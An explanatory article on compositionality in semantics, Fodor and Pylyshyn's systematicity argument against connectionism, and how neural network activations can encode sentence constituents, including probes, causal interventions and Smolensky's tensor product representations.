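# Compositional constituents in neural network representations

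## Compositional meaning and distributed activations

In semantics, the study of meaning in language, a constituent is a meaningful part of a larger expression. "Dogs" and "chase dogs" are both constituents of "cats chase dogs". Semanticists explain the meaning of a sentence by its constituents and how they combine, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thoughts must have constituents too. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle language skillfully, yet they store a sentence as long lists of numbers with no visible parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, look for parts in those lists that people can understand. They have found many candidates, but it is harder to tell whether a candidate is a part the network uses or a product of the method that found it.

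### The principle of compositionality

The principle of compositionality is the claim that the structure of a complex expression, together with the meanings of its constituents, determines what the expression means. Most current work in semantics presupposes it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004). The logician Richard Montague turned the claim into a rule in 1970. Write m(e) for the meaning of an expression e, and let F be a syntactic operation, one that builds a larger expression out of smaller ones. Then there must be a function G on meanings such that, whenever F yields a meaningful expression,

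m(F(e₁, …, eₙ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₙ)).

F determines G, so G stays the same whichever words go in. Its only inputs are the meanings of e₁ to eₙ, so the sound of the words, the speaker's intentions and the previous sentence can affect the result only through those meanings.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example sentence "cats chase dogs". Two operations build this sentence. One joins the verb to its object, giving "chase dogs", and the other joins the subject to the result. As a toy semantics, let "cats" mean the set of cats, "dogs" the set of dogs, and "chase" the relation between chasers and what they chase. The function for the verb-object operation takes the relation and the set of dogs and returns the set of things that chase dogs. The function for the subject operation then checks whether the cats belong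 to that set. "Dogs chase cats" uses the same two functions and three word meanings, but it means something different because "dogs" is now the subject and "cats" the object.

That sensitivity to place is essential. The medieval philosopher John Buridan held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. But then, as Pagin and Westerståhl point out in *Compositionality*, "All A's are B's" would mean the same as "All B's are A's". "Cats chase dogs" would also mean the same as "dogs chase cats". Adding vectors leads to the same problem.

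The rule implies a substitution test, in which replacing a constituent with a synonym must not change the meaning of the whole. If "pursue" means the same as "chase", then "cats pursue dogs" must mean the same as "cats chase dogs", because G is a function and receives the same inputs both times. Pagin and Westerståhl also prove the converse, that a language that always passes the test has a suitable G for every operation, provided that every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful. Belief reports are difficult cases for the test, because "Carla believes that eye doctors are rich" may be true and "Carla believes that ophthalmologists are rich" false if Carla does not know that the two terms are synonyms. Some philosophers conclude that true synonyms do not exist. Others think that a belief report implicitly refers to the words as well as to their meanings.

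A language without synonyms passes the test automatically, because it has nothing to substitute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives an example in which "le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "le chat pue" that the skunk eats. The word "aboie" has no shared meaning in the first two sentences, but a function from words and structure to sentence meanings still exists, because the list itself is that function. Zadrozny proved in 1994 that any language can satisfy the bare rule if one can freely choose what counts as a meaning. Most people want more than this from compositionality. They want a G that a speaker could compute, and words that make a recognisable contribution wherever they occur.

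### Productivity and systematicity

The usual reasons for believing the principle come from what speakers can do. One is productivity, the ability to understand or produce an unbounded number of new expressions. An English speaker who has never seen or heard the sentence "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television" understands it at once. She must have worked out its meaning from something she already knew, most obviously the words and the grammar.

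Systematicity is a tie between abilities. Whoever can think or understand "John loves Mary" can also think or understand "Mary loves John", and the same goes for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". If understanding a sentence means applying a rule to its constituents, the tie needs no further explanation, since the reversed sentence calls for the same words and the same rule. A tourist who had memorised whole sentences from a phrase book could easily know one and not the other. (Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this observation against neural networks in 1988.)

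Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, and neither establishes the principle as stated. They support little more than the claim that natural languages are compositional by and large. Pagin and Westerståhl object that the arguments show at most that speakers can compute the meanings of new sentences somehow, and a computable semantics need not be compositional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chess notation may be a real example of a language that is computable but not compositional. The entry "Bb5" means that a bishop moves to the square b5, but the reader knows which bishop moves, and from where, only from having followed the game. Chess players can read any number of new game records, so their understanding is productive and systematic, although the symbols in a line and their order do not determine the move. Systematicity also has gaps. It is far from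 clear that everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" understands "within a watch".

They also leave open what goes on inside the speaker. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) discusses a language imagined by the philosopher Gareth Evans, with ten names and ten predicates that combine into a hundred sentences. A speaker who knows the twenty word meanings and a rule for combining them might behave identically on those sentences to one who has memorised a hundred separate sentence meanings. Evans thought we could tell the two apart by examining their internal states, or by teaching them a new name in one sentence and seeing whether they understand it in others. Linguists studying human speakers have had to rely almost entirely on the new-word test, but both methods are possible with a neural network because every internal number can be inspected.

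### Idioms and context

Idioms are a persistent problem for the principle of compositionality. Nobody can work out that "kick the bucket" means "die" from "kick" and "the bucket", and the linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has around 25,000 idioms. The usual reply is to treat the whole phrase as a single long word, or as the product of a special syntactic rule. This reply is ad hoc unless evidence other than meaning supports it, and some idioms don't fit it. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, people say "pull legal strings", where "legal" modifies "strings" as if that part of the idiom had its own meaning.

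A word can also contribute differently to different phrases. John Searle observed that cutting the grass is a different sort of act from cutting a cake. Defenders of the principle answer that the meaning of "cut" itself varies with context and that, within any one context, the meanings of the words still determine the meaning of the phrase. This preserves the principle but makes the lexicon depend on context. In a network, a vector for "cut" that changes from sentence to sentence is therefore not in itself a failure of compositionality.

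### From tokens to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer has two components: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each component adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ as

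h′ = hℓ₋₁ + Attention(hℓ₋₁), and then hℓ = h′ + MLP(h′).

In attention, the network multiplies the vector at every position by each of three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then matches queries with keys by taking their dot products. When the query at one position has a large dot product with the key at another, the first position receives much of the second position's value.

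Suppose "cats chase dogs" is split into three tokens, one per word. At first, the vector at "dogs" depends only on that word and its position. A layer of attention can then add information about "cats" and "chase". In a model that predicts the next token, tokens can't attend to later ones, so the vector at "cats" never receives information from "dogs". A researcher interested in the whole sentence will therefore look at the last token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector there into a probability for every possible next token.

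An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so it produces 36 activations, or about 27,600 numbers, for three tokens. Information may also move between activations. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) found where BERT, an earlier transformer, encodes whether a subject is singular or plural. This information was at the subject's position in the first layer, spread over several positions in the middle layers, and at the verb's position in the last layer.

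Each number in an activation is the output of one unit, or neuron. In a distributed representation, each item is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps encode many items. For example, suppose two neurons take the values 3 and 1 for "cats", and 1 and 3 for "dogs". Both neurons are active for both animals, so neither is a cat neuron. But the first value minus the second is 2 for "cats" and −2 for "dogs", so the pair distinguishes the animals. Russin and colleagues write that such representations "have no natural notion of 'parts' or 'constituents'".

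Most single neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The common explanation is that a model has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so it encodes them in overlapping patterns. There are exceptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes neurons with a single meaning in the same layers as mixed ones. Neurons can also be a useful unit of analysis, though even one point of grammar can involve many of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

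### Features, probes and causal interventions

Verb agreement is a convenient example for introducing the tools. English speakers write "cats chase" but "the cat chases", so a model that gets its verbs right must somehow encode whether the subject is plural.

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, the space whose axes are the neurons. In the miniature example, the direction is "first neuron minus second". If plural number is a feature, activations for "cats" and "dogs" should lie further along some direction than those for "cat" and "dog", regardless of other differences between the words. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting a structure as a feature only if changing it changes the model's behaviour.

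A probe is a small model trained to read a property from activations. To build one for grammatical number, a researcher collects an activation vector h for each of many sentences, labels each "singular" or "plural", and fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive only for the plural cases. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain the information. However, a large, flexible probe can succeed by learning the task itself. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is only weak evidence that the activations represent number.

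A causal intervention changes an activation to test whether the network's output changes as predicted. Let w be the number direction, scaled to length one, and let h be the activation minus the average activation. Then h − (h·w)w is the activation with its number component removed, and h − 2(h·w)w is the activation with that component reversed. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, applied both operations to six language models, from GPT-2 Small to a model with 32 billion parameters. After "The key next to the cabinets", one model gave "is" a probability of 0.51 and "are" 0.06. Reversing the component lowered "is" to 0.01 and raised "are" to 0.75. With the component reversed during free generation, a model continued the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal". Removing the component destroyed agreement in all six models, and keeping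 only that component preserved it. This is strong evidence that the models use one direction for number. But number is a single property with two values, so this result doesn't show how the models represent the arrangement of a sentence's parts.

### Three questions about an activation

For a sentence like "cats chase dogs", three questions about the activation are easy to confuse:

- Can information about a part be read from it, for example that the subject is "cats"?
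- Is it built from reusable parts, so that whatever encodes "cats" here turns up again in the activation for "cats sleep"?
- Does the network use those parts when it computes its output?

Evans's toy language shows that a probe can decode a sentence's subject even when the network has no reusable part for that subject. A network could represent the language's hundred sentences with one neuron each. A probe that gives weight to the ten neurons for the sentences about Anna will then decode "the subject is Anna" without error. But "Anna sleeps" and "Anna sings" have no active neuron in common, so the activations contain no reusable part for Anna, and it is the probe that groups the ten neurons together. A probe trained without "Anna sings" will fail on that sentence. An intervention would not by itself expose the problem either, because replacing the whole activation with another one changes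 the output just as predicted.

The network could instead have twenty neurons, one for each of ten names and ten predicates, with each sentence activating one name neuron and one predicate neuron. These activations have reusable parts, but the later layers might still use a separate memorised response for each of the hundred pairs rather than reuse the parts. Testing this would require changing only the name and checking whether the output changes in the same way across predicates, including for pairs absent from the training data.

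Real networks also contain information that can be read from their activations but seems to have little effect on their output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the model must close each bracket with the right partner. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the activations fairly well (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth), yet removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about one point. In further interventions, however, Sharma and colleagues found that the depth and distance directions help to compute where attention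 goes. Barez and colleagues also stress that an intervention without effect does not prove the information is unused, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same output by another route.

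## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

Neural networks were tiny by today's standards when Fodor and Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* in 1988, and the dispute was about human minds. Connectionists hoped to model the mind as a network of simple units with weighted connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older "Classical" view, on which the mind is a kind of computer that operates on structured symbols. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

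1. Abilities to think come in clusters. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The clusters are too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind must explain them.
3. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts and follow the same rules of combination.
4. Representations in a connectionist network have no such parts, unless the network implements a symbol system.
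5. Connectionism therefore either fails to explain thought or offers no alternative to the Classical view.

### Symbols that contain other symbols

Classicists and connectionists agree that the mind has states that represent the world, but disagree about how those states relate to one another. In a network, as Fodor and Pylyshyn describe it, the only basic relation between two representing nodes is causal, with activity in one raising or lowering activity in the other. (A node may be a single unit or a pattern over many units.) In a Classical system, one representation can also be part of another.

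Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system Classical if it meets two conditions. First, it must have a combinatorial syntax and semantics, in which some representations are atomic, others have parts, and their contents follow the principle of compositionality. Fodor called such a system a language of thought. Second, its processes must be sensitive to structure, applying to a representation because of its form. For example, a rule that turns anything of the form "P and Q" into P works on "A and B", and the same rule works when P and Q are long formulas.

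Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two toy machines that can both infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" with a connection to a node labelled "A", so activating the first activates the second. The expression "A and B" on the tape literally contains the symbol "A", whereas the "A and B" node is only connected to the "A" node and does not contain it.

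In the strict sense, a constituent is literally contained in the whole. If A is a constituent of "A and B", then A is present as a part whenever "A and B" is present. It isn't enough that A can be worked out from the whole. For example, factoring 21 gives 3 and 7, but the numeral "21" contains neither digit.

Fodor and Pylyshyn intend this as a claim about physical brains. Some physical relation must correspond to "part of" at every level, so that "A" and "B" are related to "A and B" in the same way that "A and B" and "C" are related to "(A and B) and C". These physical parts and their arrangement must also cause the system's behaviour. A machine that stored structured expressions but whose operation did not depend on their structure would not count as Classical.

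### Why labels and patterns are not enough

In much of their 1988 paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that things in networks that look like constituents are not constituents. Labels are the simplest case. A node labelled "A and B" may have no parts, even though its label does, and renaming every node would not change how the network runs. By contrast, the symbols on a Classical machine's tape affect its behaviour. The same warning applies to interpretability. If a researcher names a direction in activation space "the subject is cats", the direction need not have parts corresponding to the name's subject and predicate.

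Distributed representations don't necessarily have constituents either. A pattern over a thousand neurons has parts, but constituents have to be meaningful parts of a meaningful whole, and single neurons may mean nothing on their own. Some connectionists built concepts out of smaller features that do have meanings, so that the pattern for "cup" included a feature for having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that these features are more like a definition of the concept than constituents of it. "Bachelor" means "unmarried man", but the phrase "unmarried man" is not part of the word "bachelor" the way "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

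A more serious proposal was to build the role into the feature. One could represent "cats chase dogs" as the set {cats-as-subject, chase, dogs-as-object}, which differs from the set for "dogs chase cats". Fodor and Pylyshyn raise several problems for this:

- "Cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object" are separate primitives with nothing in common except the way we spell them. A system could have one without the other, so the link between the two sentences remains unexplained.
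- The sets become ambiguous when thoughts combine. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" yields the features John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" yields exactly the same six.
- More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", remove that ambiguity, but then the number of primitives approaches the number of sentences. The psychologist George Miller once estimated that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

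The obvious reply is to give the features internal structure, so that "cats" is a reusable part of both "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object". Fodor and Pylyshyn think this concedes their argument, because the features would then have the same structure that sentences have on the Classical view.

### No punctate minds

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the argument from productivity was sound. But the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had denied that unbounded abilities are central to human thought, pointing to how badly people cope with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory for such failures. They then argued from systematicity, which applies even to a mind with finitely many thoughts, so they did not need to idealise anyone's abilities.

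A "punctate" mind is one whose thoughts are unrelated to one another. It might be able to think seventy-four thoughts and no others. Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that no such minds exist, even among animals without language. They bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger, but they cite no experiment. They also allow for exceptions, such as an animal that responds to the shape of a predator as a single unit.

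Inference seems to show the same pattern. Anyone who infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a version with four people, also infers it from a version with three. A Classical system draws all of these inferences with one rule, so the pattern is expected. In a network where each premise has its own node, each node needs a separate connection to the conclusion, and it would be easy to leave one out.

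Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, suggests a counterfactual reading of the connection between two abilities, on which a person would not be able to think that John loves Mary unless she could also think that Mary loves John. He considers a mind with just four thoughts, that John loves John, that John loves Mary, that Mary loves John and that Mary loves Mary. Suppose it builds them from concepts of John, Mary and loving, and then loses the thought that John loves Mary. It must have lost one of those concepts or the means of combining them, and either loss would also take away the thought that Mary loves John. Now suppose it instead uses four unstructured symbols, ◆, ♥, ♣ and ♠, one for each thought. There is no reason why losing ♥ (John loves Mary) should affect ♣ (Mary loves John).

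Aizawa also points out that the connected thoughts are related in content. The ability to think that John loves Mary is connected to the ability to think that Mary loves John, but not to the ability to think that the cat is on the mat. Shared parts explain both the connection and the relation in content without a further assumption. But the parts have to mean roughly the same thing in each thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate this with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something different in each premise, it would be hard to see why the conclusion follows. Saying that the meanings are similar would help only if that kind of similarity guaranteed the conclusion.

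Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that connectionism fails to explain systematicity because it treats the mind's representations as a list. Any collection of items can form a list, so a mind could have any collection of thoughts. A connectionist could decide to build only networks that have a node for aRb (a stands in the relation R to b) whenever they have one for bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that the connectionist must also explain what mechanism makes all minds systematic in this way, and that the only known mechanism is Classical.

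Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically. One can build a Turing machine out of simple units, and a network that implemented one would have all the constituents required. But connectionism would then be a theory of how the brain's hardware runs a symbol system. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents this as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one. Paul Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma with vectors that encode fillers and roles, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that he had failed.

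The second half of the dilemma is much less of a problem for research on language models, because someone who studies a trained network is usually not defending connectionism and would be glad to find that it implements a symbol system. They still have to show that the network has constituents and that these constituents explain its behavior.

### Thought, language and reverse compositionality

The 1988 argument often moves from sentences to thoughts. People use sentences to express thoughts, and understanding a sentence presumably involves thinking the thought it expresses. So if the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand another, the same should hold for thinking the thoughts they express. Fodor and Pylyshyn still left open how far natural languages are compositional. By 2001 Fodor had concluded that thought must be compositional and that English, strictly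 speaking, is not, because sentences leave out much of what speakers use them to express. Someone who says "It's raining" normally means that it is raining where she is, although no word in the sentence refers to a place. Fodor held that a thought cannot be incomplete in this way, because no fuller thought behind it supplies what is missing.

This later view is in some tension with the earlier argument, because if English is only roughly compositional, facts about which sentences people understand are less direct evidence for the structure of their thoughts. One could still argue from thought itself, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did with animals, but the evidence there was weaker.

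Zoltán Szabó observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the dispute over connectionism is about whether thoughts have meaningful constituents, and whether a constituent contributes the same thing to every thought in which it occurs, which is not exactly a dispute about compositionality. The question of compositionality arises only if thoughts have constituents, and even then constant contributions and compositionality are separate properties, and either can hold without the other. For example, the symbols of chess notation may each contribute the same thing everywhere without determining the move, while "cut" may contribute different things to different phrases and still help determine what each phrase means.

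Szabó thinks the dispute is closer to the question of reverse compositionality, the claim that the meaning of a complex expression determines its structure and the meanings of its constituents. Arithmetic is compositional but not reverse compositional, if we take the meaning of a sum to be the number it equals. "2 + 3" and "1 + 4" both mean 5, so nobody can tell from 5 which numbers were added. Some standard semantic theories are not reverse compositional either. If the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible situations in which it is true, then "cats are cats" and "dogs are dogs" have the same meaning, since both are true in every situation. So that meaning doesn't determine whether the sentence is about cats or dogs.

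Systematicity seems to require the reverse principle. Suppose that anyone who understands "The dog is asleep" and "The cat is awake" can work out "The dog is awake" from those sentences alone. The meanings of the first two sentences must then yield the separate meanings of "the dog" and "is awake". Fodor supported this by observing that children learn the meanings of words almost entirely from hearing them inside larger expressions. The philosopher Philip Robbins replied that this shows only that a large enough set of expressions fixes a word's meaning, not that each one does. Robbins's weaker version of the principle would also suit an interpreter who compares activations for many sentences to find the part they share.

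### Aizawa's objection

Aizawa argued that a symbol system does not explain systematicity any better than a neural network does. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his main example, a Turing machine with symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loving, hating and fearing. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not "Mary loves John", "Jane loves John" or "Jane loves Mary". The machine is compositional, because it builds its sentences from reusable parts and the meanings and arrangement of those parts determine the meanings of the sentences, but it is not systematic.

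A recursive grammar, a more powerful kind whose rules can apply to their own output, guarantees that some abilities go together but not others. If a system with such a grammar can represent a sentence S, it can also represent "not S" and "not not S". But it can represent "John loves Mary" without being able to represent "Mary loves John". Aizawa shows that for any finite set of sentences, there is a recursive grammar that generates some of them and leaves out the others.

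To get systematicity, then, the Classical theorist has to add that the grammar has no such gaps, and this looks like the move Fodor and Pylyshyn had denied to connectionists. Aizawa compares such additions with one in Ptolemy's astronomy. Seen from Earth, Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could accommodate this by stipulating that the main circles on which the two planets move stay in line with the Sun, but his basic theory would equally have allowed the planets to appear opposite it. In Copernicus's system, the two planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they cannot appear opposite it.

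The philosopher Robert Hadley noticed the same symmetry between the two theories but concluded that both explain systematicity, because each entails it once suitable hypotheses are added. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, answers that entailment is not enough when the added hypotheses are arbitrary. Accepted scientific explanations often need assumptions that the core theory doesn't force. Newton's laws allow planets to orbit at many different angles, and astronomers explain why the planets' orbits lie in nearly the same plane by adding that the planets formed from a rotating disc. This hypothesis is not arbitrary, because separate evidence supports it. Similarly, a hypothesis about how a mind or a network came to have a grammar without gaps could be a good explanation, provided that something other than systematicity supports it.

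Eponon and colleagues extend Aizawa's complaint to present-day AI. They regard techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as additions like those in Ptolemaic astronomy, and they cite models' failures on new combinations as evidence. But the complaint is about explanation and would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake, so failures on particular tasks are a separate issue.

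### Systematic by default

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept that one can contrive a symbol system with gaps, but argue that symbol systems are systematic by default. For example, a system might have a relation I, for "introduced", and three names, a, b and c. Under the simple rule, I followed by any three names is a sentence. To block the sentences in which b or c does the introducing, one must divide the names into two groups and restrict where each group may go. The restricted rule is strictly more complex, and anyone who proposes it would have to justify the extra complexity.

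Aizawa's machine can be understood in the same way. In each of its three permitted sentences, the person who loves comes before the person who is loved in the order John, Mary, Jane. The program therefore needs this ordering in addition to its grammar. Without the ordering, it would also permit all the missing sentences.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then imagine a group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store them as a list of four unanalysed items, which is probably the most efficient solution for so small a language. They grant that the minds might work this way. But if every one of these minds has all four sentences, a list doesn't explain why, because a list without bRa would be just as good, and shorter. In a grammar with two names, a relation and a rule for combining them, leaving out bRa would instead require adding an exception.

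The gap in simplicity widens quickly as the language grows. A language with a thousand names and a hundred verbs has a hundred million sentences of the form "a verbs b", but a grammar for it needs only 1,100 words and a rule. The "by default" defence is persuasive but incomplete, because it still needs a mechanism in evolution, learning or training that favours the simpler grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded this kind of account from connectionists. Steven Phillips and William Wilson were also dissatisfied with the appeal to defaults, so they looked to category theory, a branch of mathematics, for a stricter version that would pick out only the symbol systems that must be systematic.

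### How systematic are people?

The argument also depends on its first premise, and gaps such as "within a watch" are a reason to think people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest. The philosopher Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that systematicity presupposes a natural way to sort all of a language's expressions into non-overlapping categories whose members can always replace one another. Whether English has such categories is an empirical question, and claiming that it does would be a bold hypothesis.

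Other critics have called the systematicity of thought a myth, partly because Fodor supported it with everyday examples and hardly any scientific literature. Aizawa finds better support in the linguistics of the 1960s. Noam Chomsky's "central fact" about language was that speakers constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them. A child who hears the verb "likes" in "John likes Mary" can soon use it in "Mary likes John" without having heard that sentence. This is good evidence that learners use structure to extend what they know. But it is primarily evidence about language, and some philosophers and psychologists have proposed that thought is systematic only because language is. Aizawa objects that they don't explain how people could think what all these new sentences express if thought had no combinatorial structure of its own.

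Fodor's argument did not require thought to be perfectly systematic. "Just a little systematicity of thought will do", he wrote in 1987, since a theory with unstructured representations is compatible with thought having no systematicity at all. On Aizawa's reading, the task is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is. This weaker premise is much safer, but it also reduces the Classical view's advantage, because if symbol systems have no gaps by default, any real gaps in human thought need explaining too.

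Some apparent gaps in systematicity are only lapses in using an ability. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that a person who has had an unpleasant experience with someone called Bill may react differently to "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and "Claire introduced Dan to Ed", and nobody would infer that she can't understand one of them. Distinguishing an ability from its use on a given occasion is reasonable, but without independent evidence of what interfered, the distinction can be used to dismiss almost any counterexample to the premise.

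### What an interpreter has to explain

As with Evans's two speakers, correct answers about "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would not show whether a language model uses one representation of "cats" in both sentences, separate ones for cats as subjects and cats as objects, or something closer to a list. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented a network's performance as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas make the same point in reply, arguing that even flawless behaviour would not show why the abilities occur together.

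Aizawa's thought experiment about losing a concept suggests a test of the model. If the model uses one representation of "cats" in both sentences, damaging it should impair the model's handling of both but not of "birds eat seeds". If it uses two, it should be possible to damage one without affecting the other. The first result would explain why this model has both abilities. An explanation of why models in general have them together would also have to show what in the architecture or training leads a network to learn one shared representation instead of two.

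## How a vector can encode parts and their positions

If a network represented a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, it would lose the order of the words. Let cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1) in either order, and adding a vector for "chase" shifts both totals by the same amount. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" therefore get the same code, and no later computation can tell them apart. Longer vectors have the same problem. McCoy and colleagues point out that 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would also share a code, as would Lewis Carroll's "I breathe when I sleep" and "I sleep when I breathe".

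This is a case of the binding problem, the problem of how a network can record which things go together, such as a word and its position, or a colour and a shape. Cognitive scientists have mostly discussed it as a problem about the brain. It would be better to build the code for cats-as-subject from a vector for "cats" and a vector for "subject", both reusable elsewhere, than to have separate vectors for cats-as-subject, cats-as-object and so on. Separate vectors would avoid the confusion, but Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn did, that they would be too numerous and unrelated to one another.

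### Tensor product representations

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) describes a way to encode parts and their positions in a vector. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He divides a structure into fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are the positions those elements can occupy. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the subject role and "dogs" fills the object role.

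Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r. The result is their tensor product f ⊗ r (for two vectors, the same thing as the outer product), a matrix with the number fᵢrⱼ in row i and column j. The tensor product representation, or TPR, of the whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ.

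A network can hold this matrix as an ordinary vector, with one unit for each entry.

For the two sentences about cats and dogs, let subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both. With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, the codes are:

| Sentence | Subject binding | Object binding | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cats chase dogs | (1, 1; 0, 0) | (0, 0; 1, −1) | (1, 1; 1, −1) |
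| dogs chase cats | (0, 0; 1, 1) | (1, −1; 0, 0) | (1, −1; 1, 1) |

The codes are now different. Their left-hand columns are both (1, 1), the same sum of cats and dogs as before. The right-hand column is cats minus dogs for one sentence and dogs minus cats for the other, so the sign of that column encodes who chases whom. Finding the subject takes both columns, because neither is a slot for the subject.

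### Reading a part back out

Multiplying the matrix by a role's unbinding vector recovers the filler of that role. The subject's unbinding vector is (½, ½). Multiplying the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by it gives ½ + ½ = 1 in the top row and ½ − ½ = 0 in the bottom row. The result, (1, 0), is the vector for cats. The object's unbinding vector, (½, −½), gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs. For the other sentence, the same two unbinding vectors give dogs as the subject and cats as the object.

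This works because multiplying f ⊗ r by a vector u gives f times the dot product r·u. Multiplying the whole code by u gives the sum of the fillers, each weighted by the dot product of its role vector with u. The vector (½, ½) has a dot product of 1 with subject and 0 with object, so the result is 1 times cats plus 0 times dogs, which is cats. Vectors that each pick out one role in this way are called dual vectors. They exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky proved that unbinding is then exact, as long as each role has only one filler.

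Multiplying by the role vector itself, instead of its dual, is good enough if the role vectors are at right angles, as they are here. The result is then the right filler at the wrong length. If the role vectors are not at right angles, the result also includes other fillers. For example, if object were (1, 0), "cats chase dogs" would be (1, 1; 1, 0), and multiplying by subject would give (2, 1), or two parts cats to one part dogs. Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. The dual vector for subject in this case is (0, 1), and multiplying by it still gives exactly cats.

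In the matrix (1, 1; 1, −1), the top row comes entirely from cats and the bottom row from dogs, because each word vector has only one nonzero number. With the distributed vectors used earlier, cats = (3, 1) and dogs = (1, 3), every entry combines a number from each word. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (4, 2; 4, −2), where the 4 at the top left is 3 from cats plus 1 from dogs. The same unbinding vectors still recover (3, 1) for the subject and (1, 3) for the object. A researcher who examined these four units one at a time would find no unit for cats, dogs, subject or object.

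At the other extreme, setting subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1) turns the columns into ordinary slots, with the subject's vector on the left and the object's on the right. Many early networks worked like this. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had a separate pool of input units for each of seven letter positions. Smolensky treats slots as a special case of TPRs and shows that, with a few qualifications, a network with only linear units would behave the same with slots as with distributed roles. However, the usual learning rules would affect the two networks differently, as would damage to particular units. The equivalence also does not hold if the units are nonlinear.

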